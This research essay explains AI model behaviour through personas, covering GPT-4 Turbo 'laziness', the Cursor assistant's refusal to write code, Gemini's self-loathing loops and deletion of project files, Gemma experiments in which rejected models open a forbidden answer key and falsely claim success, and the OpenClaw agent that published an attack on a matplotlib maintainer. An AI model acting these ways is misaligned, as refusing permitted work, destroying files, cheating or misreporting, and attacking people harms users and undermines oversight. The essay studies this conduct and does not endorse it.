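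In this persona explanation, the character is an ordinary worker at the end of the year. In the weighted sum over characters from the first section, a December date would add weight to writers who are winding down and give shorter replies. For this to happen, text written in December has to be noticeably less thorough, and the model has to connect that difference with a date in a system prompt. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the chief technology officer of Databricks, told CIO Dive that December text in the training data might be less detailed, though he found the idea "a little surprising".

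The hypothesis fits the timing poorly because Mollick's post and the Thanksgiving complaint both came in November, before the model could have received a December date.

Rob Lynch, head of product at a legal data company, tested the idea directly and described the results in a December 11 post that Willison quotes. Lynch gave GPT-4 Turbo a single coding task, implementing a machine learning method without libraries. He wrote two system prompts, one giving the month as May and the other as December, and collected 477 replies with each. The average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a drop of about 5%. A t-test, a standard way to compare two averages, gave a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. If the month made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in four million tries.

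Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, tried to reproduce the result and reported on December 12 that he still found no effect "at N=240". He also argued that Lynch had used the wrong test, because the reply lengths were not normally distributed. Van der Watt (2023) reports in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* that Arawjo ran a test suited to such data and found no significant difference.

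The objection to the t-test is the weaker of Arawjo's two points. The test requires the averages to follow roughly a bell curve, and averages of 477 replies usually will, even if the individual replies don't, so Lynch's p-value was probably about right for the replies he collected.

The failed replication matters more, and we can roughly estimate how much from Lynch's numbers. A gap of 212 with that p-value implies that the lengths of individual replies had a standard deviation of about 630. If the effect was real and Arawjo used the same task and settings, he would have had about a 96% chance of detecting it with 240 replies for each month, or about 74% if 240 was his total for both months. So he could have missed a real effect, but he probably would have detected it.

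### What a test of the date would need

Even if Arawjo had found the same gap as Lynch, the winter break hypothesis would still have been far from proved. All 954 of Lynch's replies came from one coding task and two system prompts. A sample that large can show precisely whether those two prompts lead to replies of different lengths on that task, but not whether the difference would hold for other tasks or whether winter has anything to do with it.

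*Can We Count on LLMs?* calls this kind of mistake the fixed-effect fallacy. It reports repeated tests of GPT-4 on simple tasks such as counting items in a list and multiplying two numbers. Trivial changes to a prompt's wording, or to the kind of items in the list, shifted accuracy by far more than chance variation between samples could explain. A result from one wording therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, however many times the experimenter repeats it. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, raise a similar concern about the whole field, which lacks clear guidelines on method.

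Two papers from autumn 2026 measured how much a model's output changes between any two dates, a comparison that Lynch's test lacked. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) ran six open models on four standard benchmarks and changed only the date in the system prompt. The models always chose the most likely next piece of text, so a rerun with the same date gave exactly the same output. Between two randomly chosen dates in 2024–2026, the length of an answer changed by an average of 5% to 27%, depending on the model, and a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%.

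Changing the date by one day has almost no seasonal meaning, yet it had about two-thirds of the effect of changing to a random date within three years. Most of the effect must therefore come from the model's sensitivity to small changes in its input. Lynch's 5% is at the bottom of the range that arbitrary dates produce. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since he averaged hundreds of varied replies to one task while Zahran and colleagues compared single replies to many tasks. Still, a gap of that size between two dates doesn't need a special explanation.

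*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with every date in 2024. The gap between a model's best and worst dates reached 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 7 on writing code and 14 on mathematics. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions showed almost no trend over the year, with a median correlation of 0.02 between date and score.

That correlation alone could miss a winter slump, because winter falls at both ends of the calendar year. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' comparison between models is stronger evidence. If training text taught models to slacken in December, different models should do badly on the same dates. But a given date moved two models' scores in the same direction 51% of the time, almost exactly what chance would produce. They also found that one model's accuracy varied as much across six wordings of the system prompt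 as it did across dates. They conclude that the date acts as noise specific to each model and dataset.

Neither paper repeats Lynch's experiment. They test different models, and the search for patterns measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which give a model little chance to skip work. GPT-4 Turbo could have had a winter effect that later models lack. But the hypothesis attributed the effect to the way people write, and other models learn from much the same kind of text.

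The date in a system prompt can make a model refuse work. Zahran and colleagues searched for the most disruptive date in any year and found that some dates far from the present lowered the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by up to 36.5 percentage points. They trace the losses in the two Llama models mostly to refusals. A seasonal habit would not explain why the worst dates included years such as 1963 and 3846, far from the training cutoff stated in the same system prompt.

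A fair test of the winter break hypothesis would use many tasks and several dates in each of the twelve months. It would also separate the season from the month, for example by telling the model that its user is in Australia. If the persona explanation is right, the slump should then move to June or at least shrink. Reply length alone is a poor measure of character because many other things affect it, so the test would also look for other signs that the explanation predicts, such as suggestions to resume the project in January.

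### What did reduce the laziness

Aider had a practical reason to deal with the problem because its users needed complete files. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a benchmark of 89 tasks in which the model had to move a method out of a large class in a Python program. An automatic check compared the size of the moved method with the original, so a model couldn't pass by replacing the code with a comment.

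GPT-4 Turbo left lazy comments in 12 of the 89 tasks and scored 20% with Aider's existing edit format. Aider then asked for the edits as unified diffs, a standard format that marks each line as new, deleted or unchanged. The number of tasks with lazy comments fell to 4, and the score rose to 61%.

Aider's explanation is close to a persona explanation. In Aider's account, programs usually read diffs, and programs are rigid, so a model writing a diff behaves as if it is producing data for a machine. In the older format, it behaves more as if it is talking to a person, who can be trusted to fill in the gaps. People who answer coding questions online often show only the relevant lines. The behaviour depended on the kind of document the model was writing, as a persona explanation predicts.

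Aider also tried to change the character directly, with prompts about being tireless and diligent, but reports that unified diffs beat every alternative by a wide margin. Another popular remedy, telling the model that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and suffered from "truncated code trauma", lowered the score with both formats. A kind or greedy human helper would presumably have tried harder. GPT-4 seems to have learned which kinds of text contain complete code, and there is little sign of a worker-like character that could be motivated to try harder.

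The earlier version of GPT-4, from June 2023, scored only 26% with the older format and 59% with diffs. Although 28% of the files were too large for it to read, its low score and its improvement with diffs suggest that the weakness existed before the winter.

OpenAI tried to fix the laziness with a new version of GPT-4 Turbo, announced on January 25 in *New embedding models and API updates* (OpenAI, 2024), that was meant to complete tasks such as writing code more thoroughly. Early in February, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). But Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* found that on Aider's benchmark the new model did better than the November one with the older format but worse with diffs, and judged it lazier overall.

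### The Cursor refusal

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in assistant that runs on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In March 2025 a user called janswist was making a racing game with it by "vibe coding", which means describing what a program should do and letting a model write it. After about an hour and 750 to 800 lines of code, the assistant refused to write the code for the game's skid marks.

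Cursor's assistant told the user, "I cannot generate code for you, as that would be completing your work." It said the code handled how skid marks fade and told him to develop the logic himself, so that he would understand the system and could maintain it. The version of the message in *Coding AI refuses to write code, tells user to learn programming* ends with a general principle labelled "Reason": "Generating code for others can lead to dependency and reduced learning opportunities."

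In a bug report on Cursor's forum, *Cursor told me I should learn coding*, janswist (2025) interpreted the refusal as a limit of 800 lines. Other users said that they had generated far more code, in one case over 1,500 lines, and had never seen such a message. Futurism reports that janswist kept telling the assistant to continue generating code and got much the same reply each time. He also described himself as a senior developer, so the advice to learn programming was a poor fit for him.

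TechSpot soon reported a persona explanation from users of the forum Hacker News. They suggested that the assistant had picked up its attitude from sites like Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions and often discourage hand-holding.

Cursor then gave a simpler explanation in the forum thread. Judging from the screenshot, janswist seemed to have pressed the "Quick Question" button or used its shortcut, which makes Cursor tell the model that it can't write any code and may only answer in text. According to Cursor, the model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was asked for more code when it couldn't write any, and ended up telling the user to do it himself. The ordinary submit button would probably have produced the code.

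janswist agreed that this was what had happened. He hadn't known that the panel was meant for questions and small improvements, and he still thought it was funny "to see attitude from AI model".

A hidden instruction accounts for details that the Stack Overflow explanation leaves out. The assistant had written hundreds of lines without complaint and then stopped abruptly. It kept refusing when the user insisted, as it would if every new request went through the same button. Other people had passed 800 lines without trouble because the number of lines did not cause the refusal. Nothing here suggests that the model wanted to avoid work either, since it would probably have done the job if he had pressed a different button.

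### The cause of a refusal and the reason given for it

Cursor's instruction explains why the assistant refused, but not why it gave the reason it did. The assistant could truthfully have replied that it was unable to write code in this panel. Instead, it replied that writing the code would be bad for the user. A learned character may explain why it justified the refusal as a teacher would.

The two parts can be written as separate probabilities:

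P(refusal and lecture | conversation) = P(refusal | conversation) × P(lecture | refusal and conversation)

Given the ban on code, any character that follows instructions would almost certainly refuse to write it. A persona could still affect the chance that the refusal comes with a lecture about learning. The Stack Overflow explanation attributed the whole message to a character, so it was wrong about the refusal, though it may still be partly right about the lecture.

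The persona could also have been a tutor. The message is preachy, but unlike a stereotypical forum regular, it doesn't mock the user or ask what he has tried so far. Its worries about dependency and lost learning opportunities sound more like a tutor or a school's homework policy. The ban on writing code may itself have suggested that character, because people who help with a program but refuse to write any of it are very often teaching. On this account, the ban directly caused the refusal and was also a clue about who was speaking, and the model added what else such a character would say.

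A model that has to refuse without knowing why may also guess at a reason. Cursor's description of its instruction includes a ban on code but no purpose for it. Protecting the user's education is a reasonable guess, and a model could make it without having a character with stable traits.

Another possible explanation is a habit from post-training. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, found that older models rely on fixed formulas. Of 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, 72% used the same words to apologize and say it couldn't help. Newer models vary their wording more and tend to give reasons. If post-training rewards refusals that include a reason, a model may give one even when a button actually caused the refusal. The label "Reason:" in the Cursor message looks more like a template than a person talking, although Cursor's own prompt may have asked for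 it.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. The experimenter would give Claude 3.5 Sonnet the racing game file and the request for skid marks, with and without the ban on code. The model should write the code when there is no ban, which would confirm Cursor's account of the refusal. The experimenter would then keep the ban and remove whatever makes the exchange look like a forum thread or a lesson. For example, the request could come from an automated build system, which has nothing to learn, or the prompt could give a mundane reason for the ban.

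| Change made while the ban on code stays | If the model is writing as a teacher | If it has a fixed habit | If it is guessing at a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Talks about learning and shows other teacherly traits | Talks about learning in much the same words each time | Talks about learning, with few other traits |
| An automated build system makes the request | Seldom talks about learning | Still talks about learning | Gives some other reason |
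| The prompt says the panel can't display code | Gives that reason but stays teacherly | Still talks about learning | Gives that reason and stops |

The model should keep refusing in every row, because the ban hasn't changed, and only the justification should vary. People who don't know which version produced a reply would have to judge whether it sounds like a teacher, using a list of traits written beforehand, such as asking what the user has tried or offering a hint instead of an answer.

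The experiment would also need dozens of programs and many wordings of both the request and the ban, because running the skid-mark request 477 times would repeat Lynch's mistake. Language may also matter. Another user in the same Cursor thread said Gemini refused to write code when he asked in Turkish but started at once when he made the same request in English. The cause could be a difference in how Turkish- and English-speaking programmers talk to beginners, or just weaker training in Turkish, and a test in several languages would help to tell which.

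## Gemini models that despaired and gave up

Cursor's assistant sounded like a patient teacher when it refused to write the skid-mark code. Three months later, programmers began reporting a very different kind of refusal from Google's Gemini models, which would fail repeatedly at a task, call themselves worthless and sometimes quit.

On June 23, 2025, Duncan Haldane posted a screenshot of one such message on X. The blog post *Self-loathing AI* (2025) reproduces it. Gemini wrote, "The code is cursed, the test is cursed, and I am a fool." It said it was quitting, advised Haldane to find "a more competent assistant" and said it would delete the project. According to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'*, Gemini then deleted the code files it had created.

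A Reddit user got a longer outburst while Gemini was debugging a program in Cursor. According to PC Gamer, the model began "cautiously optimistic" but soon called itself "a monument to hubris" and "a broken man", and predicted that it would have a stroke. It declared itself a disgrace to its profession, its family and its species, then to the planet and to all possible and impossible universes. It ended by repeating "I am a disgrace" 86 times. Android Authority's *Google says a fix for Gemini's shame spiral is on its way* (2025) mentions another user whose Gemini spiralled similarly while merging files.

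Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, replied on August 7 that this was "an annoying infinite looping bug" and that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day". Google did not say what was looping. According to a Google DeepMind spokesperson quoted by Windows Central, the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic, and the company had already released updates to address it.

### Panic in Pokémon

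Google had already described something similar in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (July 2025). The report covers a project in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played the video game Pokémon Blue live on the streaming site Twitch. When its Pokémon were low on health, the model repeatedly wrote in its thoughts about the need to heal them or escape from the dungeon, which Google calls simulated "panic".

The model also seemed to reason worse at these times. For stretches of play it stopped using its pathfinder, a second copy of Gemini with instructions for planning routes. This happened often enough for viewers to notice, but Google gives no counts. A weakened team deep in a dungeon is also a difficult position for any player, and that difficulty could have caused both the panicked text and the mistakes.

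Text the model wrote could also remain in its context for a long time. The software running the game summarised the model's actions every 100 turns and fed the summaries back to it. Google describes "context poisoning", in which a false statement gets into these summaries or the list of goals and is hard to remove. Gemini spent many hours trying to find tea for a thirsty guard, although that item exists only in later remakes of the game. So a Gemini model could get stuck on an idea unrelated to distress.

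### A frustrated programmer, a loop, or both

Marks and colleagues give a persona explanation for the coding outbursts and the Pokémon panic. They think the model represents the Assistant as human-like and predicts that a human in its position would be upset. They know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward emotional language, and some of Gemini's outbursts appear to hurt its performance, so it is hard to see why a developer would train for them. Since they work at Anthropic, they have no inside knowledge of how Google trained Gemini.

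The wording of the outbursts supports a persona explanation. Gemini spoke of disgracing its family and having a stroke, which could happen to a programmer who had been fighting a bug all night but not to a chatbot. It also used the word "cursed", which programmers apply to code that fails for no visible reason. PC Gamer likewise guessed that the model had learned its despair from programmers.

No programmer would write "I am a disgrace" 86 times, though, and a repetition loop explains this better than a persona does. Language models can fall into such loops because a document that has already repeated a line many times will probably repeat it again. If each repetition after the first has the same probability p, a run of 86 has probability p⁸⁵, which reaches one half only when p is about 0.992. Once repetition was that likely, the model was almost certainly continuing a pattern in the text,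 and the speaker's character had little to do with it.

A loop doesn't explain why the line the model repeated was an insult to itself. It explains even less of Haldane's message, which opens with a decision to quit and hardly repeats anything. The two explanations are compatible if the character accounts for the first self-criticism and repetition accounts for the later ones. Each harsh sentence gives the model more evidence that the speaker is in despair, as in the worked example of the forum scold, and also gives it a phrase to copy.

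Depending on what Kilpatrick meant, a bug may also have set off the outbursts by keeping the assistant in a cycle of failed tests long after it should have stopped. In that case, fixing the bug would end the outbursts, but the persona explanation could still be right.

### Experiments with repeated rejection

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, produced this kind of distress on demand by giving models a task and rejecting every answer. Many of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution, such as reaching 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 along the way. The prompt falsely stated that someone had verified a solution. Other tasks were ordinary questions, such as what the capital of France is, and requests from real chatbot users. Conversations ran for three to eight turns. Most rejections were neutral, along the lines of "No, that's not right. Try again",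 but some were sarcastic or aggressive.

They tested models from seven families, sampling 4,000 responses from each. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the strongest negative emotion in each response from 0 to 10, and they counted 5 or above as high frustration. Claude had to quote explicitly emotional language, so long effort alone didn't count. When GPT-5-mini rescored 260 responses, 78% of its ratings were within a point of Claude's.

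Gemma 3 27B, a larger version of the open Google model that Kumaran and colleagues used, showed high frustration in 35% of its responses on average. In the eight-turn puzzles the figure was over 70%, and some replies broke down into capital letters and rows of crying emojis. The Gemini 2.5 models also expressed unusual distress but stayed coherent. Models from the Qwen, OLMo, Grok, Claude and GPT families all had rates below 1%.

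Gemini's distress occasionally turned into refusal. Gemini 2.5 Flash told one user, "I will not respond to 'Wrong' or 'Incorrect' messages." Soligo and colleagues worry that more capable models might act on such distress in more harmful ways, for example by holding back effort.

They also varied the test to find out what drove Gemma's decline:

| Version of the puzzle test | Mean frustration by the end | Share with high frustration |
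|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rejections | 5.5 | Over 70% |
| "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejections | About 1.7 | Negligible |
| Rejections, with Gemma's earlier replies hidden | 3.4 | About 14% |
| Rejections, with the whole history in one user message | 5.7 | 77% |

Being stuck on an impossible puzzle wasn't enough to upset Gemma. That counts against a pure looping explanation, because a long conversation full of similar failed attempts gives a model plenty to repeat. Rejection raised Gemma's frustration even when it couldn't see its earlier replies, but raised it far more when it could, so the distress was self-reinforcing, as the combined explanation predicts.

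However, hiding the replies removed the emotional phrases Gemma might copy, the signs of what sort of character was speaking, and the record of Gemma's failed attempts all at once. One way to separate their effects would be to keep the failed calculations but rewrite the earlier replies in a calm voice.

### Where the distress came from

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can show which stage of training produced a trait. If the trait is already strong in the base model, it probably came from the pre-training text. If it gets stronger afterwards, post-training has amplified it, intentionally or not.

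Soligo and colleagues made this comparison for Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. Base models don't reliably answer as an assistant, so the researchers gave all six models the same unfinished replies to continue. They took 20 frustrated replies from post-trained Gemma and cut each one off just as the first emotional phrase appeared. They also cut the ten replies about number puzzles at an earlier point, about 20 tokens in, when the text was still neutral. Claude then paraphrased the fragments so that Gemma's style wouldn't give it an advantage. Each model wrote 50 continuations of every fragment.

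The three base models were fairly similar. On the ordinary questions, 14% of base OLMo's continuations showed high frustration, compared with 8% of base Gemma's and 5% of base Qwen's, so Gemma was not the most distressed before post-training. The families diverged after post-training. From the neutral openings, Gemma's rate of high frustration rose from 2% in the base model to 6% in the post-trained one, while the post-trained versions of Qwen and OLMo never reached that level.

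These results only partly support the persona explanation. All three base models could write a distressed speaker without any assistant training, so they probably learned to do so from human text. But human text can't explain why Gemma produces despairing text and Qwen doesn't. Either Google's post-training made the distressed speaker more likely, or it failed to make it less likely the way other developers' training did.

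The evidence is limited because Claude paraphrased only the last reply in each conversation. The earlier replies were still post-trained Gemma's own, and that model may have continued them more faithfully than the other models did because they were in its usual style. The neutral openings also came from only ten conversations.

A commenter under the LessWrong version of *Gemma Needs Help* suggested that sycophancy caused the despair, since a model trained very hard to please might despair when it can't. If so, Google may not have rewarded despair at all. In persona terms, training that rewards abject apologies would favour anxious, eager characters, who take failure badly. Even Gemma's calmer replies show some of this anxious eagerness. One that the judge scored 0 for negative emotion includes the line "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase".

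Soligo and colleagues couldn't test this idea because they had no access to Google's training data. *Gemma Gets Help*, a later study, offers indirect support. It used consistency training, which teaches a model to behave the same way when an irrelevant part of the prompt changes. This greatly reduced Gemma's frustration and made the model less sycophantic and harder to push into other personas. These traits may share a cause, but a method that makes a model steadier in general could reduce all of them even if their causes are separate.

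### Training the distress away

Soligo and colleagues tried to reassure Gemma by telling it that it was naturally calm and that proving a puzzle impossible would count as a win. Its mean frustration score in three-turn conversations fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of responses still showed high frustration.

They then fine-tuned Gemma on 650 calm replies, which didn't help either. In a second attempt, they generated the replies with a prompt describing an expert teacher who enjoys explaining why puzzles are impossible and never gets defensive. Frustration rose slightly, and in one of its worst replies the new model claimed to be sweating. A simple persona account would predict a calmer model, since every example is evidence for a calm character. The new model's replies were more than twice as long and contained more prose, and the researchers suspect that this gave the model more opportunity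 to express emotion.

Direct preference optimisation worked much better. This method trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, making the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. Soligo and colleagues paired 280 frustrated replies about number puzzles with calm ones and trained Gemma on the pairs once. The average rate of high frustration fell from 35% to 0.3%. Frustration also fell with ordinary questions and hostile users, and the model's scores on mathematics and reasoning tests didn't drop.

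The training prevented spirals but didn't teach Gemma to get out of them. When the researchers had the retrained model continue a partly written, extremely distressed reply, 38% of its continuations still showed high frustration, about the same as for the base model.

In *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma* (2026), Dhoot and Shah ran much the same rejection test on Gemma 4, Google's next version, and found far less frustration than in Gemma 3. They also rewrote each model's first six replies to sound more frustrated. Gemma 3's later replies stayed frustrated, while Gemma 4's largely recovered. Measurements of Gemma 4's internal activity placed it closer to its normal Assistant behaviour, which fits their guess that Gemma 3's distress came from a weaker hold on that character. They don't know what Google changed.

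### Whether the internal state changed too

A model that stops writing "I give up" may only have learned not to express despair. Soligo and colleagues looked for signs of this in two ways.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the last ones are closest to the choice of words. Training only the last 20 layers did little, while training a few near the middle worked almost as well as training them all. This suggests that the training did more than suppress emotional wording, since changing the late layers should have been enough for that.

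They also measured how strongly the middle layers favoured 1,200 words for emotions such as anger and sadness. In one frustrated conversation, the original Gemma's anger score was 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of its first reply. When the retrained model processed the same conversation, its scores for anger and sadness never exceeded 0.2. The text was identical, so calmer replies can't explain the difference.

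This is good evidence that the training weakened Gemma's internal representation of negative emotion as well as its expression. It doesn't show that Gemma ever felt distress. The researchers also caution that hidden emotions would be hard to detect, because any measure of them could only be checked against the emotion in the text.

In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) asked whether the internal signs of frustration predict what Gemma does. They gave Gemma 3 27B either seven rejections or seven neutral replies, then opportunities to misbehave, such as opening a forbidden answer key, falsely claiming success or quitting. It misbehaved 65% of the time after rejections and 49% after neutral replies. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, so rejection had little effect on how often Gemma quit.

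Internal measures of frustration and desperation helped predict this misbehaviour, but the judge's rating of how frustrated Gemma sounded did not. It is less clear whether the internal state caused the cheating. Artificially increasing desperation inside the model did not increase misbehaviour, although the researchers made only small changes.

They also fine-tuned Gemma on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, rewritten as a narrated account, and on examples of it finding and fixing mistakes. When they gave the original and retrained models identical histories of seven rejections, the retrained one showed less internal frustration and misbehaved less. Rejection had raised the original model's frustration measure by 1.2 standard deviations, and the version trained on calm narration scored only 0.42 lower. The retrained models also misbehaved less after neutral conversations,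 so most of the improvement in behaviour wasn't specific to handling rejection.

Dhoot and Shah scored Gemma 4's private reasoning separately from its replies. They found that the replies sounded more frustrated with each rejection, while the reasoning stayed analytical. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, frustration rose in both. The error bars were wide, but if the result holds up, some of Gemma 4's remaining frustration may be a way of addressing the user that has little effect on how it works through the problem.

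## The coding agent that attacked a software maintainer in 2026

In February 2026, a coding agent using the name MJ Rathbun attacked a volunteer on a public website for turning down its code. The Gemini models, by contrast, aimed their worst insults at themselves, inside a coding session. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools, so it can act without waiting for a person's next message.

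The volunteer was Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. He told the story in four blog posts, all titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a computer and to online accounts. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) describes how OpenClaw stores the agent's memories on the owner's machine, along with a file called SOUL.md that describes the agent's personality. A scheduler activates the agent at intervals, for example to post on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

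### Order of events

On February 10 the agent opened a pull request (a proposed code change) to replace one function with a faster equivalent where the swap was safe. Shambaugh had found this speedup himself, and said that describing and measuring it had taken him longer than making the change would have. He had left the change undone so that a beginner could learn from it, and the task was labelled "Good first issue".

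Willison noticed that the account's profile had a row of crustacean emoji, a common sign of an OpenClaw agent. Shambaugh closed the request, saying that the issue was "intended for human contributors". Matplotlib required new code to have a human in the loop who could show that they understood it. Shambaugh wrote in his first post, archived by the reference site Longterm Wiki, that the maintainers had adopted this rule because coding agents were flooding them with poor contributions.

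The agent recorded what it did next in a log, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026). It looked up Shambaugh's past contributions, wrote a post called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", published it on its own website and linked to it from the closed request. The log lists the post and the link under the heading "Counterattack" and includes "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons.

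The post, about 1,100 words long, argued that maintainers should judge code on merit and called Shambaugh a hypocrite because he had contributed a 25% speedup himself but rejected the agent's 36% one. It attributed the rejection to ego, insecurity and fear of competition. Shambaugh says it also presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet to argue that he was "better than this".

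The agent's hypocrisy argument was weaker than it looked, because the 36% it set against Shambaugh's 25% was Shambaugh's own measurement of his own idea. In Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, an archived copy of the request, the agent credits its performance figures to the benchmarks in the original issue, which Shambaugh had run. Those benchmarks gave only 24% for another version of the operation.

Another maintainer explained on the pull request why the project reserves some issues for newcomers. Shambaugh added a long and fairly gentle reply, in which he called the post "a wholly inappropriate response to having a PR closed". He said that such personal attacks would normally bring an immediate ban, but that he would hold off because the situation was new. He wrote that the agent should first have left a comment asking for an explanation. He also asked AI agents not to lobby the maintainers about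 their AI policy.

The agent then published an apology, dated February 11 like the attack. The copy at Longterm Wiki begins, "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer". The blogger DeepakNess quotes the agent's promise to "do better about reading project policies before contributing". The attack stayed online. The maintainers later decided that the speedup was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted it from anyone.

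### What the operator disclosed

Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward in an anonymous statement, much of which Shambaugh reproduces in his fourth post. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. He had told the agent to check GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, for replies and deal with them. He had also told it to keep a blog about its work, including its dealings with people on GitHub, so that he could read the blog instead of getting messages.

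The operator's messages to the agent were mostly a few words long, such as "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me". He said that he had not told the agent to attack Shambaugh and had not read the post before it went up. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, he replied, "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes his conditional apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

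He also published the personality file, which opens, "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" It then lists principles, some of which the agent followed much more closely than others.

| Line in the file | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| "Have strong opinions." | Called the closure prejudice |
| "Don't stand down." | Published the attack, then apologised |
| "Call things out." | Accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy by name |
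| "Charm over cruelty" | Called him insecure |
| "Brevity is mandatory." | Wrote about 1,100 words |
| "Don't be an asshole." | Attacked a volunteer in public |

Shambaugh was struck most by how ordinary the file was. It contains no instruction to retaliate, research people or pressure maintainers. The only line that might relate to rejection is one about not letting "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". The file also contains none of the usual tricks for getting a model past its safety training.

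### What remains unverified

Almost everything known about the operator's role comes from the operator himself. One sentence in his statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but he probably left out "not", because the sentence stands between two denials and contradicts the rest of the statement. The agent had posted most of the same personality file on its blog, but the operator could also post there, so the match is only weak evidence for his account.

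Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. One of his reasons is the timing. GitHub records in his third post show that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared eight hours into that period. The research and writing were also too fast for someone working by hand.

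That is strong evidence that software did the work, but much weaker evidence that nobody asked for it, since a one-line message from the operator would have left the same trace on GitHub. The agent's later comments don't settle whether anyone asked. In one, it said that guidance to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing" had come only after the incident. This supports the operator's account of the timing, but the wording differs from what he reported, and the agent also claimed to have deployed itself.

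A reader of Shambaugh's blog suspected the operator had been role-playing through the agent and had taken the rejection personally. She thought the attack differed too much from the agent's other posts, and that current models lose track of much simpler stories. If she is right, the episode is evidence about the operator's temper, and the personality file may explain very little.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study that collected public reports of AI misbehaviour, mentions posts saying that the bot later resubmitted its code under a different persona, but Shambaugh's three follow-up posts don't mention this. The AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* entry notes that nobody has identified the model behind the attack. The operator said he switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

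### How a short description becomes a whole character

If the operator's account is true, he wrote, or at least allowed, a page of advice about tone, and the agent took on the persona of an aggrieved campaigner, with traits nobody had asked for. These included a theory about Shambaugh's motives, a sense of injustice and a plan to document future incidents.

On a persona explanation, the model inferred these traits from the file, much as Cursor's assistant may have inferred a teacher from the ban on code. Each line can be mild while the combination describes a quite specific character. Suppose one programmer in a hundred is a habitual fighter, and a line like "don't stand down" is five times as likely to describe a fighter as anyone else. One such line raises the chance that the character is a fighter to only about 5%, but four independent lines raise it to about 86%. Real lines overlap, so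 four would raise it less, but an author who checks them one at a time could easily miss their combined effect.

The same reasoning suggests why "Don't be an asshole" and "Charm over cruelty" did so little. These instructions are also things that a certain kind of person writes, and someone who promises "no sugarcoating" and says that everything short of being an asshole is "fair game" may well be harsher than average. The rule against being an asshole was also vague enough that a character who felt wronged could think he was following it. In its log, the agent presented the attack as self-defence and recorded the lesson "Don't accept discrimination quietly".

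OpenClaw's standard personality file is milder than the published Rathbun file. The parts Shambaugh quotes include "be genuinely helpful", "have opinions" and "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." The Rathbun file calls for strong opinions, replaces "becoming someone" with being important and a god, and omits the line about being genuinely helpful.

It isn't clear who made these changes. The standard file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator said he didn't know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared. A slightly combative agent might make the file slightly more combative, and because each session starts from the last one's edits, its character can drift a long way. Shambaugh considers this possible but points to lines that look typed by a person. One is the free speech line, which misspells "amendment", so a person probably wrote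 at least that one.

The operator also said that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that Moltbook has agents fetch a file of instructions from its server every 30 minutes and follow it. The instructions include "be the friend who shows up". That advice is harmless, but it shows that people other than the operator also wrote text that could shape the agent's character.

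### The file, the genre and the task

The personality file accounts well for the agent's refusal to let the matter drop, but less well for the style of the post. The file specifies short answers, jokes and well-placed swearing, yet the attack was long, and *Two Hours of War* is humourless and contains no swearing. If the model had simply been playing the character in the file, it should have shown these traits along with the combativeness. Blog posts are normally longer than chat replies, however, so this is only moderate evidence against the file being the main cause.

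The content of the agent's post more closely resembles a familiar kind of complaint, in which a rejected contributor accuses the maintainers of gatekeeping. The agent's main points, that code should be judged on its merits and that the maintainer was protecting his ego, are standard in such posts. Shambaugh's wording may have contributed. He closed the request because of who had made it, without commenting on the code, and people who write about being rejected for who they are tend to write about discrimination. One reader of his blog argued that a rejection on technical grounds would have avoided the conflict. The agent's apology was also conventional and included lessons learned. It doesn't fit well with a character who never stands down, though the operator's remark about acting more professional may have prompted it.

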